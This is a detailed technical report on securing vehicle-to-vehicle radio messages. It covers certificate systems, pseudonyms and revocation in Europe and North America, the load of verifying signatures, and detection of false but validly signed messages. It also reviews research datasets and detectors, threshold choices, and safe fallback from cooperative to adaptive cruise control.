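| How cars obtain certificates | ETSI TS 102 941 | IEEE 1609.2.1 |
| Requirements for cars | Profile from the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an industry group | SAE J2945/1 for DSRC, SAE J3161/1 for C-V2X |
| Rules for the authorities | EU certificate policy and security policy | No common policy |

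European law does not require carmakers to follow the European column. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) states that the Commission adopted a regulation on V2X in 2019, but Parliament and the Council objected, and it never took effect. Work on a replacement had not gone beyond the Commission's plan to start a study in 2026.

### Attacks that signatures stop

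| Attack or fault | Does the signature check stop it? |
|---|---|
| An outsider invents a message | Yes, because the outsider has no valid certificate |
| Somebody alters a message on its way | Yes |
| Somebody records a message and sends it again much later | Yes, if the receiver's clock is right |
| An insider attacker signs false content | No |
| The sender's own sensor is wrong | No |
| Somebody jams the radio channel | No |

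Cars usually take the time from satellite signals, which weakens the defence against old messages. In a test by Jiménez and colleagues, false satellite signals caused a commercial radio unit to get its position wrong. If similar signals set a receiver's clock back, the receiver might accept old messages and reject new ones.

An insider attacker can get a false message signed without breaking the cryptography. In principle, the private key never leaves a protected chip, but an attacker who controls the rest of the radio unit can have the chip sign a false speed.

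If an authority can link a signature's certificate to a vehicle, investigators can later establish which car's credentials signed a false message. That may deter some owners from sending false messages, but it would not deter someone who has taken over another person's car.

### Pseudonyms and revocation

If a car always signed its messages with the same certificate, anybody with receivers at a few junctions could track it by recording when it passed each one. To prevent this, cars switch between short-lived certificates, called pseudonyms, that do not identify the vehicle.

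Cars sign messages with short-term certificates, which ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for transport systems, lists as authorisation tickets in Europe and pseudonym certificates in North America. Each car also has a long-term certificate, the enrolment credential, which it uses only to request new short-term ones.

When a car switches pseudonyms, the receiver's list of neighbours loses one car and gains another in the same place. The receiver has to work out from position and speed that they are the same car, and it can't check messages sent under the new pseudonym until it has received the new certificate. In a platoon with 5-metre gaps, a switch during braking would be especially disruptive, so it makes sense for cars to postpone it.

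A car may also hold several valid pseudonyms at once, and an insider could use them together to appear as several cars. Two correctly signed messages may therefore come from one vehicle, which is a problem for a receiver that uses messages from other cars to confirm an emergency braking message.

Authorities also need a way to exclude a car that misuses its credentials. An expert whom Wille and colleagues interviewed described the two approaches:

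- In the United States, authorities distribute lists of revoked certificates, and cars ignore messages signed with them.
- In Europe, authorities mainly rely on short lifetimes. They refuse to issue new pseudonyms to the car, and its old ones soon expire.

Neither revocation lists nor short certificate lifetimes are better in all cases. According to the expert, they work equally well when distributing a list takes as long as a certificate lasts. Both leave a gap during which receiving cars still accept the attacker's messages. With revocation lists, the gap lasts until the list reaches the receiving car, which may take a long time in an area without mobile reception. With short lifetimes, the gap depends on how many pseudonyms the attacker's car has already stored. A car with a three-month supply could go on signing for up to three months.

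Somebody also has to notice the misuse before either process can start. In the constant spacing platoon, a false acceleration of 1 m/s² closed the gap in 7 seconds, so revocation can prevent an attacker's later crashes but is unlikely to prevent the first.

### When a car cannot check messages fast enough

Checking a signature takes very little time. Papadimitratos, Calandriello and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of Vehicular Communications Security on Transportation Safety*, assumed 3 milliseconds for a signature alone and 7.2 milliseconds for a signature with a new certificate. A car at 120 km/h travels 24 centimetres in 7.2 milliseconds, which hardly matters. The danger is that messages arrive faster than the car can check them and a queue builds up.

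If *N* vehicles are in range and each sends *f* messages a second, the receiver has to check *Nf* signatures a second. With 160 vehicles and 10 messages a second, it has to check 1,600 a second, so each check can take at most 0.6 milliseconds. If each check takes 3 milliseconds, the receiver can check only 333 a second.

The actual load is lower because Papadimitratos and colleagues let the receiver ignore vehicles travelling in the opposite direction, and because interference between transmissions stops many messages from arriving. The table shows their simulated load on two motorways when cars attach the certificate to only one message in 50.

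| | Four lanes | Eight lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in range | 80 | 160 |
| Of these, in the same direction | 40 | 80 |
| Signatures to check every 100 ms | 26 | 38 |
| Time needed at 3 ms each | 78 ms | 114 ms |

On the eight-lane road, the receiver gets 114 milliseconds of work every 100 milliseconds. If it checks messages in order of arrival and discards none, it falls behind by about 0.14 seconds every second. After 7 seconds, a new message waits about a second, long enough to make the warning in the motorway example nearly useless.

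A sensible receiver would check the most urgent messages first, such as those about nearby braking. It can drop an old awareness message, since the same car will send another within a tenth of a second. However, it has to read a message to judge its urgency before it knows whether the signature is valid. An attacker without credentials could therefore report braking just ahead in messages with invalid signatures. They would all fail the check, but checking them first would delay the genuine messages.

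#### The 2008 crash simulation

Papadimitratos and colleagues also simulated how signatures affect safety. In the simulation, the first car in a line of 100 made an emergency stop on a wet road. The cars averaged 80 km/h and were about 20 metres apart, and drivers took between 0.75 and 1.5 seconds to react to a warning or to brake lights.

Without V2V, 80% to 100% of the cars crashed. This is not very surprising, because the average time gap of 0.9 seconds was shorter than the average reaction time of about 1.1 seconds. With unsigned messages, around 10% crashed. With signed messages the share was slightly higher, but with the best settings it was almost the same as with unsigned messages.

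The small difference came from the size of the messages and from missing certificates. A signature and certificate added 141 bytes to a 200-byte message, and longer messages are more likely to collide on a busy channel. Cars can save space by leaving the certificate out of most messages, but a receiver that misses a certificate then has to wait for the next one. When only one message in 50 carried a certificate, the wait was at least 5 seconds, and crashes rose slightly. Sending the certificate several times in a row each time a car changed its pseudonym removed most of this disadvantage.

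The simulation assumed that every car could check all its messages in time, but the same study found that the processors then under consideration could not do this on the eight-lane road. The result is therefore good evidence that larger messages do little harm, but not that the whole system would have worked on 2008 hardware.

Hardware has improved a lot since then. V2X chips now have dedicated circuits for checking signatures, and some makers advertise around 2,000 checks a second, which would be enough to check every message from 160 vehicles. Wi-Fi-based V2V usually runs at 6 megabits a second, or about 2,200 messages of 341 bytes, so the chip could check nearly as many messages as the radio channel can deliver. An attacker could then hardly overload the chip, but could still flood the channel and keep genuine messages from getting through. The advertised rates may not hold in production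 cars, since no independent measurements under such a load seem to be public.

### Who issues the certificates

All of this depends on the authorities behind the certificates. Root authorities certify the authorities that issue certificates to cars. Keyfactor's *C-ITS ECA Overview* describes the European system, in which a policy authority decides which root authorities are trustworthy and a trust list manager signs the list of them. A car that uses the list accepts certificates issued under any root authority on it, so one careless root authority could let false senders into the whole system.

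How hard is it to get on the list? Misell's talk, given in October 2026, promised to explain how "you (yes, you!)" can get a root authority onto it. This sounds alarming, but the EU has three levels of trust list, and the requirements differ a great deal. Wille and colleagues describe them as follows:

- Level 0 is for tests and pilot projects. Applicants only have to declare that they meet the requirements.
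- Level 1 is for real operation, with some exceptions from the rules.
- Level 2 is for real operation in full compliance.

At Levels 1 and 2, an independent auditor has to approve the root authority. An individual with a root authority on the Level 0 test list would be using the system as intended. The announcement of Misell's talk does not specify a level, so its claim is consistent with the official rules but is not evidence that an outsider could get production cars to accept false messages. That would require a car that still trusts the test list, a mistake carmakers should check for before selling the car.

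A more immediate weakness is that the common system came late. Microsec, a Hungarian certificate issuer, wrote in 2024 that only the Level 0 list was working. INTEGRITY Security Services (2025), an American issuer, announced in September 2025 that it had been accepted at Levels 1 and 2.

By 2019, Volkswagen had been selling cars with Car2X for years and ran its own root authority. Austria's motorway operator had to choose a root authority that year and used Volkswagen's, because no other carmaker had suitable cars on the road. An Austrian expert told Wille and colleagues that messages signed under the EU's own root authority would be completely secure, but that cars would not trust the signer and so would not show the messages to the driver.

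Outsiders also have trouble checking the issuers. TÜV NORD's *Customer list Trust Service Provider according to C-ITS Certificate Policy* gives 27 February 2026 as the expiry date of the audit certificate for Volkswagen's root authority. The list does not show whether the audit has lapsed, because the German auditor includes only certificates that its customers agree to publish. A carmaker needs better information than this to decide whether it can rely on another company's root authority.

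North America has no common list of trusted certificate issuers. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) reports that neither the United States nor Canada has an accepted certificate policy. A few issuers have written their own, and outside auditors have no agreed standard to check them against. If two cars get their certificates from issuers whose root authorities do not recognise each other, each car rejects the other's messages. 5GAA wrote a draft policy to solve this, based partly on the rules web browsers use for website certificates. It observed that commercial incentives alone had not produced an agreement.

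Radio units can also become invalid as they age. European units have to meet security requirements that change over time, such as the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Protection Profile Vehicle C-ITS station* (2026). Staff at Eviden, the French company that runs the EU's root authority, told Wille and colleagues that a unit made in 2024 might no longer be valid in 2029. Many cars stay on the road for 15 years or more, so authorities will have to choose between accepting old units with weaker protection and excluding cars whose drivers may have come to rely on V2V.

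### Whether the data are good enough

An honest sender with valid credentials can still send wrong data. If the front car's reported position is accurate to within 5 metres, it is good enough to warn of a queue a kilometre ahead. But motorway lanes are usually 3.5 to 3.75 metres wide, so it is not good enough for a function that brakes only for vehicles in its own lane. A certificate can show that the sender is genuine, but whether the receiver should trust the data also depends on what it will use them for.

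5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) proposes a way to establish trust in the data, called "mutual trust". The proposal builds on 5GAA's 2021 idea of labelling values with an ASIL. The receiver would get metadata on how accurate the data are, what the sender uses them for, and how the sender's maker developed and maintains the system that produced them.

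| How often it changes | Examples | How the receiver would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever | ASIL of the components, abilities of the sensors | Certificate from the vehicle's official approval, sent at first contact |
| Sometimes | Whether the sensors are working in conditions they were designed for | Special message at each change |
| All the time | Accuracy of the position, faults in components | Together with the data |

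Awareness messages already include some of this information, such as a figure for the accuracy of the sender's position, but nothing about faults in the components that calculated it.

5GAA gives the example of a sensor made for adaptive cruise control. It measures distance and speed straight ahead very well but may have blind spots at the sides, which do not matter for cruise control. The blind spots could be dangerous if another car uses the same data to keep in its lane. The receiver would also need to know whether an area without reported objects is empty or hidden from the sender's sensors.

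A sender that detects a fault in itself can either stop transmitting or continue and report the fault. 5GAA prefers that it continue, because the vehicle that acts on the data is generally responsible for its own actions and should have as much information as possible. Steady transmission also makes it easier to notice when communication has failed.

#### Who vouches for the metadata

Much of the proposal's value depends on the certificate issued when a vehicle is approved. The organisation that tests a new model would also check how the carmaker developed the sensors and software, and would certify the result. This is much better evidence than the carmaker's own word. 5GAA acknowledges that the proposal would need common rules among carmakers, regulators, testing organisations and others, along with commercial and political will.

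Such a certificate describes the vehicle as its maker designed it. It cannot show that a camera is still aligned after a bump in a car park, or that the owner has not modified the software. The receiver has to rely on the sender's own report for anything that changes after approval. If the sender fails to detect a fault, it will label a wrong value as reliable. The certificate would also make an insider attacker's false values more convincing.

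A full description of the conditions a sensor is designed for could be many times larger than the sensor data. Carmakers may also not want to reveal how their systems work or accept liability for this metadata. As a partial solution, 5GAA suggests standard classes of sensor, so that a car sends only its sensor's class number. This protects trade secrets and saves space.

Detailed metadata could help to identify a car even after it changes pseudonym, because 5GAA would have cars send the metadata again after each change. If only one car on a stretch of road has a certain combination of sensor classes, anyone listening can recognise it under its new pseudonym. Coarser classes would protect privacy better, but would give the receiver less information for deciding whether to brake.

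Liability may be the most difficult obstacle. Under 5GAA's principle, a carmaker is responsible when its car brakes because of another maker's data, even though it cannot inspect the system that produced the data. If the other maker refuses liability for its metadata, the carmaker has little reason to let its car do more than warn the driver.

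## Detecting signed messages that are false

A car can still check whether the content of a correctly signed message is plausible. This is called misbehaviour detection, and *VASP* (Ansari, Petit and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the second line of defence after signatures. It covers false messages caused by broken sensors as well as by attacks.

### One false report and the checks that could catch it

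Suppose an insider attacker drives the front car in the motorway example. The car cruises at 120 km/h and sends awareness messages ten times a second. These messages suddenly report braking at 8 m/s², although the speed and position they report are still correct. The table lists the checks roughly in order of how much information they need.

| Check | What it needs | Result | Time after the first false message |
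|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | One message | Not caught | – |
| Jump in acceleration | Two messages | Caught, but the same limit rejects some real emergency stops | None |
| Acceleration against speed | About a second of messages | Caught | 0.9 s |
| Own radar, front car in view | A clear line to the sender | Caught | 0.2 s |
| Own radar, front car behind the van | The van's movement | Weak evidence only | More than 1 s |
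| Other senders | An equipped car that can see the front car | Caught | 0.1 to 1 s |
| Learned model | Suitable training data | Uncertain | About 0.1 s for attacks it recognises |

**Physical limits.** This check rejects values that no road car can reach, such as an acceleration of 30 m/s². A false report of braking at 8 m/s² passes, because that is normal for an emergency stop on a dry road. A related check rejects positions beyond radio range. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl found in *VeReMi* (2018) that a range check and a simple speed check catch different attacks, so there is good reason to use both.

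**Consistency over time.** *Physics Joins AI* (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2025) treats a rate of change in acceleration of up to 8 m/s³ as fully plausible and anything above 20 m/s³ as implausible. The acceleration in the false report jumps by 8 m/s² in a tenth of a second, or 80 m/s³, so the report fails this check immediately.

However, if a car takes 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, its acceleration changes at about 27 m/s³, which is also over the limit. A carmaker would have to allow for such stops, and then a false report of braking that builds up at a realistic rate would pass too.

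The reported speed is stronger evidence that the report is false. With braking at 8 m/s², it should fall by 0.8 m/s with every message, but it stays the same. Ghiro and colleagues treat a speed as implausible if it differs from the predicted speed by more than 25%. The difference reaches 25% after 0.83 seconds, so the receiving car can detect the false report at the next message. This works only if the car checks the change in speed over the whole period. From one message to the next, the error is about 2.5%, well below the 10% at which Ghiro and colleagues start to lower the score.

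If a car waits 0.9 seconds for this check, its driver loses nearly all of the extra second of warning that V2V provides.

The receiving car can use its own sensors to check a message saying that the car in front is braking. If the front car is in view, radar can measure whether it is slowing down, and a camera might show that its brake lights are off. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) assumes a new sensor reading every 100 milliseconds. If the receiving car treats a speed difference of 1 m/s as suspicious, it needs two readings to flag the message.

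If the van is in the way, the radar measures the van. At first, the van's steady speed is only weak evidence that a braking message is false, because its driver would take about a second to react to real braking.

A third car may be able to see the front car and report its speed in a collective perception message, which the receiving car can compare with the speed the front car sent. Gaber and colleagues describe an earlier system, MISO-V, that used neighbours' observations to identify an invented vehicle at a T-junction. The tested car made a different driving decision once it had rejected that vehicle. Few cars are equipped today, so there will often be no third car to send a report, and an attacker with several pseudonyms can send false reports that appear to come from several cars.

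**Learned models** find patterns in past messages instead of applying fixed limits. Some learn from examples of attacks. *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (Boddupalli, Rao and Ray, 2021) trains its model only on normal driving, because there is very little real attack data. The model predicts the acceleration that CACC would normally request and raises an alarm if the actual request differs too much.

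### False values that agree with one another

An attacker could also make the reported speed and position match the false braking. The messages would then look the same as those from a real emergency stop, so checking them alone could not reveal the attack.

The second car's own radar can still show that the message is false if the front car is in view. If the van hides the front car, the contradiction takes longer to appear. For example, if the van is 33 metres behind the front car and keeps its speed, the front car's reported position falls back until it coincides with the van's after about 2.9 seconds. That overlap is impossible, but by then the second car has probably braked.

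Small errors are also difficult to detect because they take time to become noticeable. In the constant spacing platoon, overstating acceleration by 0.4 m/s² was enough to close a 5-metre gap. At 120 km/h, the resulting speed error takes about nine seconds to reach 10%. Radar would reveal a speed error of 1 m/s after 2.5 seconds, when the gap has shrunk by only half a metre.

Radar is a very good check on the messages used for cruise control, because the car ahead is normally in view, but a poor check on emergency warnings, which are most useful when the hazard is hidden.

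Ansari and colleagues tested detectors against 68 attacks. They rated detection as high if precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of false messages caught) were both at least 80%. Detection was high for 37 attacks, medium for 6 and low for 25. It was high for one of the two attacks with false emergency braking and medium for the other. It was also medium for an invented vehicle that approached normally before it "braked".

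A precision of 80% means that one in five rejected messages is genuine, so these ratings are less reassuring than they look. Ansari and colleagues also simulated attackers who are harder to detect because they send true messages most of the time.

### Datasets and test platforms

Researchers need messages they know to be false, but real traffic provides hardly any, so they simulate them. A dataset contains recorded messages with labels, while a platform runs the simulation.

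| Name | Type | Attacks | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeReMi (2018) | Dataset | 5, all on position | Luxembourg |
| VeReMi Extension (2020) | Dataset | Position, speed, timing, repeated messages, flooding and false identities | Luxembourg |
| F2MD (2020) | Platform | 20 | Depends on the simulation |
| VASP (2023) | Platform | 68 | Depends on the simulation |
| VeReMi NextGen (2026) | Dataset | 15, including false braking | Ingolstadt, city and motorway |

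F2MD simulates attacks, each car's detection of them, and the cars' reports to a central authority. Kamel, Wolf and colleagues used it to produce *VeReMi Extension*. VASP added attacks on emergency braking and intersection warnings. Ansari and colleagues rate the older detectors from F2MD and VeReMi as poor on 57 and 66 of their 68 attacks, respectively. This comparison is rather unfair because they took the ratings from publications that covered only 20 and 5 attacks, so most of the low ratings are for attacks that nobody had tried on those detectors.

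*VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) addresses several weaknesses of the older datasets. It includes cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, sensor errors and pseudonym changes. The training and test data come from separate areas, so a model cannot score well just by memorising certain roads. One vehicle in five is an attacker. According to VeReMi's *Datasets*, these attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version.

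NextGen labels a message as false only if a value deviates by more than a set threshold, so it is less suitable for testing how well detectors catch small errors. It also omits received signal strength, which the 2018 dataset included. A receiver can use signal strength to judge whether a sender is as far away as it reports.

### Results from recent detectors

#### Fixed rules with a neural network

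Ghiro and colleagues combined the rules described above with a small neural network that examines the last five messages from each sender. Each part classifies the message as true or false with a confidence level, and if they disagree, the more confident result is used. If only the jump in acceleration breaks a limit, as can happen in a real emergency stop, the rules classify the message as false but with low confidence, so the network's result can override theirs.

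The table shows their results on VeReMi data.

| | Genuine messages rejected | False messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 9.5% | 86.4% |
| Neural network only | 1.0% | 99.6% or more for seven attacks, 93.7% for repeated messages |
| Both | 0.0% | 99.7% or more for seven attacks, 93.8% for repeated messages |

In the attack with repeated messages, the attacker resends a chosen neighbour's messages after a delay. Each message was accurate when the neighbour sent it, so the values are consistent with each other.

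Ghiro and colleagues then tested the detector in a simulated platoon of four cars travelling at 100 km/h, with a time gap of 0.5 seconds and ten messages a second. It usually reacted to the first false message. The average reaction time was about 0.1 seconds, but a few cases took up to about 0.5 seconds. When the detector raised an alarm, the platoon increased its gaps and switched to ACC. This reduced the share of runs with a collision from 100% to 0% for three attacks (a frozen position, random positions and a false stop). Some collisions still occurred with repeated messages.

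This is strong evidence that detection can be fast enough, but the choice of attacks makes detection look better than it is. The cars used the Ploeg controller. When van der Heijden and colleagues tested that controller, false positions caused no crashes because it measured the gap by radar. In the new simulation, the cars seem to have calculated the gap from reported positions instead. None of the eight attacks falsified acceleration alone, although false accelerations made the Ploeg controller fail almost completely in the earlier tests.

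#### Learning with missing data

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) tested how well a model detects false messages when part of the data is missing. The model runs on a roadside computer and learns from rewards and penalties for its decisions. With 20% of the values missing at random, it classified 92% of the data correctly when the false positions were random (F1 0.86) and 82% when the false position stayed the same (F1 0.88).

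The detector handled ordinary gaps in reception better than a standard decision-tree method, but it often missed false values that blended in with those gaps. Poor reception can therefore help an attacker, even if the detector works well in poor reception when there is no attack.

#### Loose and strict limits

FORESEEN (2026), an Italian research project, checked a simulated three-car platoon for distances that stayed too short for several steps in a row. In the attack, the first follower's position, speed and acceleration were all false but consistent with one another. The table shows the share of runs in which the check on that car's satellite-based distance raised an alarm.

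| Limit | No attack | Slowly changing error | Rapidly changing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: any short distance | 40% | 100% | 43% |
| Strict: only critically short distances | 1% | 92% | 0% |

Neither limit is very useful for detecting the rapidly changing error, because the strict one misses it and the loose one raises almost as many alarms without an attack as during one.

With the slowly changing error, the following car's radar measured a critically short gap in every run. This alarm is reliable but comes only after the cars have got too close.

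### Why recorded messages do not show whether a crash was avoided

Vehicles in a recorded dataset do not react to the false messages. Hermann and colleagues first simulate normal traffic and then alter the saved messages, so a car following one that falsely reports braking drives on as before, whether or not the detector catches the report. Gaber and colleagues point out that such edits also leave out the later messages that a real reaction would have produced.

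A detector with a high average detection rate can also react too late. If an attacker sends 600 false messages in a minute and the detector misses only the first six, its detection rate is 99%. But the driver has already received a false warning, and a car that brakes automatically may have started to brake.

Answering the safety question requires a simulation in which the detector's decision changes how the car moves, as in the platoon simulations by Ghiro and colleagues. Gaber and colleagues simulate a much wider range of attacks but have not yet added detection.

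### What a small false alarm rate means on the road

If a car has 50 neighbours that each send 10 messages a second, it receives 500 messages a second. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would then reject one genuine message every two seconds on average.

At the same load, the rules by Ghiro and colleagues would reject about 48 genuine messages a second on their own, and the neural network alone would reject about 5. The 0.0% for the combination is rounded, so the actual rate could be anything below 0.05%, which allows up to one false alarm every four seconds. These rates come from data with only one message a second, and Ghiro and colleagues expect the rules to do better at ten. The review *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a detector for platoons with a detection rate over 92% and a false alarm rate under 13%. If the false alarm rate is per message, the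 detector could reject up to 65 genuine messages a second.

To have only one false alarm an hour, the car would need a rate of about 0.00006%.

Most single rejections do no harm, because the same neighbour sends another message a tenth of a second later. A car could also wait for three suspicious messages in a row before raising an alarm, which would delay detection by 0.2 seconds. Errors are not independent, because a car that leaves a tunnel with a wrong satellite position will send a series of odd messages. False alarms would therefore be more frequent than the one in about 23 days that an error rate of 0.1% would produce if errors were independent.

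A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of false messages and rejects 0.1% of genuine ones. Nearly every alarm is correct if 30% of all messages are false, but about 99 in 100 alarms are triggered by genuine messages if only one message in 100,000 is false. Datasets in which 20% or 30% of vehicles attack therefore make precision look far better than it would be on a normal road.

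### Where to set the threshold

A detector is more likely to reject a true message in an emergency than at other times, and doing so can leave the driver without a warning. Hard braking, skidding and swerving are rare in normal driving, so a detector trained on normal driving is more likely to flag messages that report them.

A stricter detector therefore reduces false braking but increases missed warnings. Let *p* be the probability that a message is false, *F* the harm from acting on a false message and *M* the harm from ignoring a true one. Acting is the better choice if

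*pF* < (1 − *p*)*M*.

If a needless response and a missed one are equally harmful, the car should act whenever the message is more likely true than false. If a needless warning does a tenth of the harm of a missed one, the car should warn the driver until *p*, the probability that the message is false, reaches 91%. Needless automatic braking does more harm than a needless warning (a larger *F*), so the car needs to be more certain before it brakes. It can therefore reasonably warn the driver about a doubtful message without braking by itself.

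Safety engineers can estimate *F* and *M* from the hazard analysis, but *p* depends on attackers' abilities and motives, which security analysts know better. If the security team sets the threshold alone, it may consider only the attacks it stops. Sedar and Kalalas, for example, penalise missed attacks more than false alarms because they consider missed attacks the greater safety risk. That is sensible for many messages, but flagging a genuine emergency warning as false may be more dangerous than missing a fake one.

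Boddupalli and colleagues adjust the threshold to catch even small anomalies that noticeably affect the car's safety or efficiency. An attack that stays below the threshold should then do little harm. This approach suits cruise control better than emergency warnings, because small errors in cruise control have small effects at first, while a single emergency message can trigger the whole response.

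### What happens after detection

Only the receiving car can respond in time. A car travelling at 120 km/h needs about 10.5 seconds and 192 metres to stop, assuming the one-second reaction time and comfortable braking of 3.5 m/s² used in *LAST-V2X* (2026). Emergency braking at 8 m/s² takes about 4 seconds, excluding reaction time.

**Ignoring the message** takes effect immediately and is enough for a warning system. Cruise control still needs data about the car ahead, so it has to switch to a mode that works without the message. *Resilient Interval Observer-Based Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under FDI Attack* (2026) cites earlier work in which detection protected cars better when the controller could also withstand false data.

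**Reporting the sender** of a false message helps other drivers later. The receiving car sends its evidence to a central Misbehaviour Authority, which compares reports from many vehicles. This takes seconds at best, and much longer if the car has no connection. The authority also has to wait until it has enough reports to make a decision.

SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) sets out a format for these reports in North America, and ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) does so in Europe. However, ETSI notes that the European certificate policy leaves the requirements for the reporting system to a future version. Carmakers can therefore build the reporting function before anyone has settled what the authority must do with the reports.

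The authority also has to guard against false reports. A suspicious message with its signature is good evidence, because the reporting car cannot forge another car's signature. A radar reading is weaker evidence because it comes only from the reporting car, and an attacker could invent readings to try to get an honest car excluded.

**Revoking the certificate** is the slowest response and may take months to take full effect. The authority should be more careful than the receiving car, because wrongly revoking a certificate excludes a vehicle for much longer than a tenth of a second. Ansari and colleagues assume faults are temporary and attacks are persistent, but that rule would classify a permanently misaligned sensor as an attack.

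The misbehaviour authority's part of this process has had less testing than the part in the car. CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021) describes a French project, SCA, that evaluated detection in vehicles through simulation, bench tests and road tests, but evaluated the authority's methods only in simulation, with F2MD.

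## Falling back to the car's own sensors

A car that rejects messages or stops receiving them can switch to ordinary ACC, which no radio message can mislead. Whether ACC is a safe state depends on how close the car is to the one ahead when it switches. A follower in Plexe's constant spacing platoon drives 5 metres behind the car ahead, whereas ACC in the same simulator aims for 33 metres at 100 km/h.

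Graceful degradation is an orderly step down through less capable modes. A truck might go from platooning to cruise control that uses messages only from the vehicle directly ahead, then to adaptive cruise control (ACC), and finally to manual driving. Modes that rely less on messages usually need a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, which takes time to open.

### The gap that each mode needs

*Platoon Stability and Safety Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Alipour-Fanid, Dabaghchian and Zeng, 2017) calculates the shortest time gap at which a line of eleven vehicles is string stable. In its model, radar measures distance and speed, and the radio carries only the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, ten times a second. The table also includes a figure for jamming from Alipour-Fanid's earlier work, as quoted by van der Heijden and colleagues. The last column shows how many 4.5-metre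 cars could pass in one lane per hour if they drove in an unbroken line.

| Mode | Shortest stable time gap | Gap at 100 km/h | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACC, all messages arrive | 0.284 s | 8 m | 8,100 |
| CACC, a jammer blocks some messages | 1.7 s | 47 m | 1,900 |
| ACC | 2.101 s | 58 m | 1,600 |

Blocking only some of the messages removes most of CACC's advantage over ACC. The jammer's position also matters. With a time gap of 1 second, a jammer above the first follower made the platoon unstable, but one above the fourth vehicle did not. With the jammer above the fourth vehicle, more messages got through near the front, so the cars there corrected most of the error before it reached the rest of the line.

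The minimum time gap for ACC in the table applies to only one control law. Plexe's ACC needs a little over 1 second even though its engines and brakes respond with a lag of 0.5 seconds, while the ACC in this study needs twice as long with a lag of only 0.1 seconds. It may need even more than the table's 2.1 seconds. For this type of controller, the time gap has to be at least √(2/*k*), where *k* is its weight on the gap error. With the study's value of 0.25, that is 2.8 seconds. At 2.1 seconds, a very slow disturbance would still grow by about 2% from one car to the next, which a simulation could easily miss. A carmaker needs to know the minimum time gap for its own ACC before relying on it as a fallback.

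### From the last message to a normal gap

The car first has to detect that something is wrong. One missing message is little evidence of a fault, because radio messages often get lost. Suppose a car expects ten messages a second and loses 10% of them at random. If it falls back after three missing messages in a row, it will fall back needlessly about every two minutes. Waiting for five reduces this to about once every three hours but delays detection by 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels 5.6 metres at 100 km/h. Real losses come in clusters, for example behind a lorry, so needless fallbacks would be more frequent.

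Another risk is that the car ahead brakes during the switch. In the earlier example of jamming with 5-metre gaps, the follower hit the car ahead after 1.7 seconds at about 21 km/h. If the follower switches to Plexe's ACC after half a second, it still hits the car ahead after about 2.3 seconds, but at only 8 km/h.

Even if no car ahead brakes, the follower has to open the gap. At 100 km/h, the gap is 28 metres shorter than Plexe's ACC requires, so the ACC starts to brake at 2.4 m/s². The table shows what happens next if the car ahead keeps its speed. Its values ignore engine and brake lag.

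| Time after the switch | Gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 m | 0.18 s |
| 2 s | 8 m | 0.30 s |
| 5 s | 14 m | 0.54 s |
| 10 s | 21 m | 0.81 s |
| 20 s | 29 m | 1.06 s |
| In the end | 33 m | 1.20 s |

For roughly the first five seconds, a 0.5-second brake lag alone takes up the whole time gap, leaving little or no margin if the car ahead makes an emergency stop.

#### The vehicles behind

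A single car that falls back to its own sensors slows by about 8 km/h for a few seconds, which the driver behind can easily handle. Jamming can make a whole platoon fall back at once. In a platoon of eight cars, each of the seven followers has to widen the gap ahead of it by 28 metres, so the last car has to drop back 198 metres in total. With Plexe's ACC, it would slow from 100 to about 61 km/h within roughly eight seconds.

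The braking never exceeds 2.4 m/s², so an attentive driver behind the platoon can avoid a crash. But a drop of 39 km/h for no visible reason could start a queue on a busy motorway. A gentler transition takes much longer. If the last car slows by no more than 10 km/h, it needs at least 71 seconds to drop back 198 metres, and some cars ahead of it stay too close together for much of that time.

### How far apart the cars have to be

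*A Functional Co-Design towards Safe and Secure Vehicle Platooning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much a fallback reduces the distance cars need between them to avoid a collision. In its scenario, four cars are travelling at 100 km/h when the leader stops almost at once. If the cars did not detect the attack, they needed 47 metres in simulation and 51 metres by calculation. If they detected it and switched to ACC, the reported distance was 9 metres.

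The 9-metre figure cannot be right for real cars. If the leader stops on the spot, the next car has to stop within the gap. From 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) in 9 metres, that takes

27.8² / (2 × 9) ≈ 43 m/s²,

which is four to five times what tyres can manage on a dry road. A car that braked at 9 m/s² from the first instant would still hit the leader at 89 km/h. Perhaps the simulated ACC had no realistic limit on its braking.

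The two larger figures are only just believable. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, so a gap of 51 metres leaves a tenth of a second to react.

The experiment still supports the claim that detection shortens the distance a platoon needs. It also suggests a useful way for security and safety engineers to work together, because they can convert a detection time directly into a following gap. In the more usual case, the car ahead makes an emergency stop and the follower can brake just as hard. If detection takes 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, as in the platoon simulations by Ghiro and colleagues, and the brakes take another 0.5 seconds to respond, the follower needs a gap of 17 to 28 metres at 100 km/h. That is two to three times the reported 9 metres, even though the leader no longer stops on the spot.

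### Triggering the fallback on purpose

An attacker who cannot get a false value past the detector may still be able to trigger it by jamming or by sending an obviously false message. The platoon then opens its gaps and slows down, as designed. If it closes up again as soon as reception returns, the attacker can repeat the attack and make the vehicles behind brake each time. If it instead stays in ACC for several minutes before closing up, a few seconds of jamming would make it lose its short gaps for all that time.

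The fallback should also be limited to the vehicles affected. If one sender looks suspicious, only the vehicles that use its data need to fall back to their own sensors, but every follower needs to if all messages stop.

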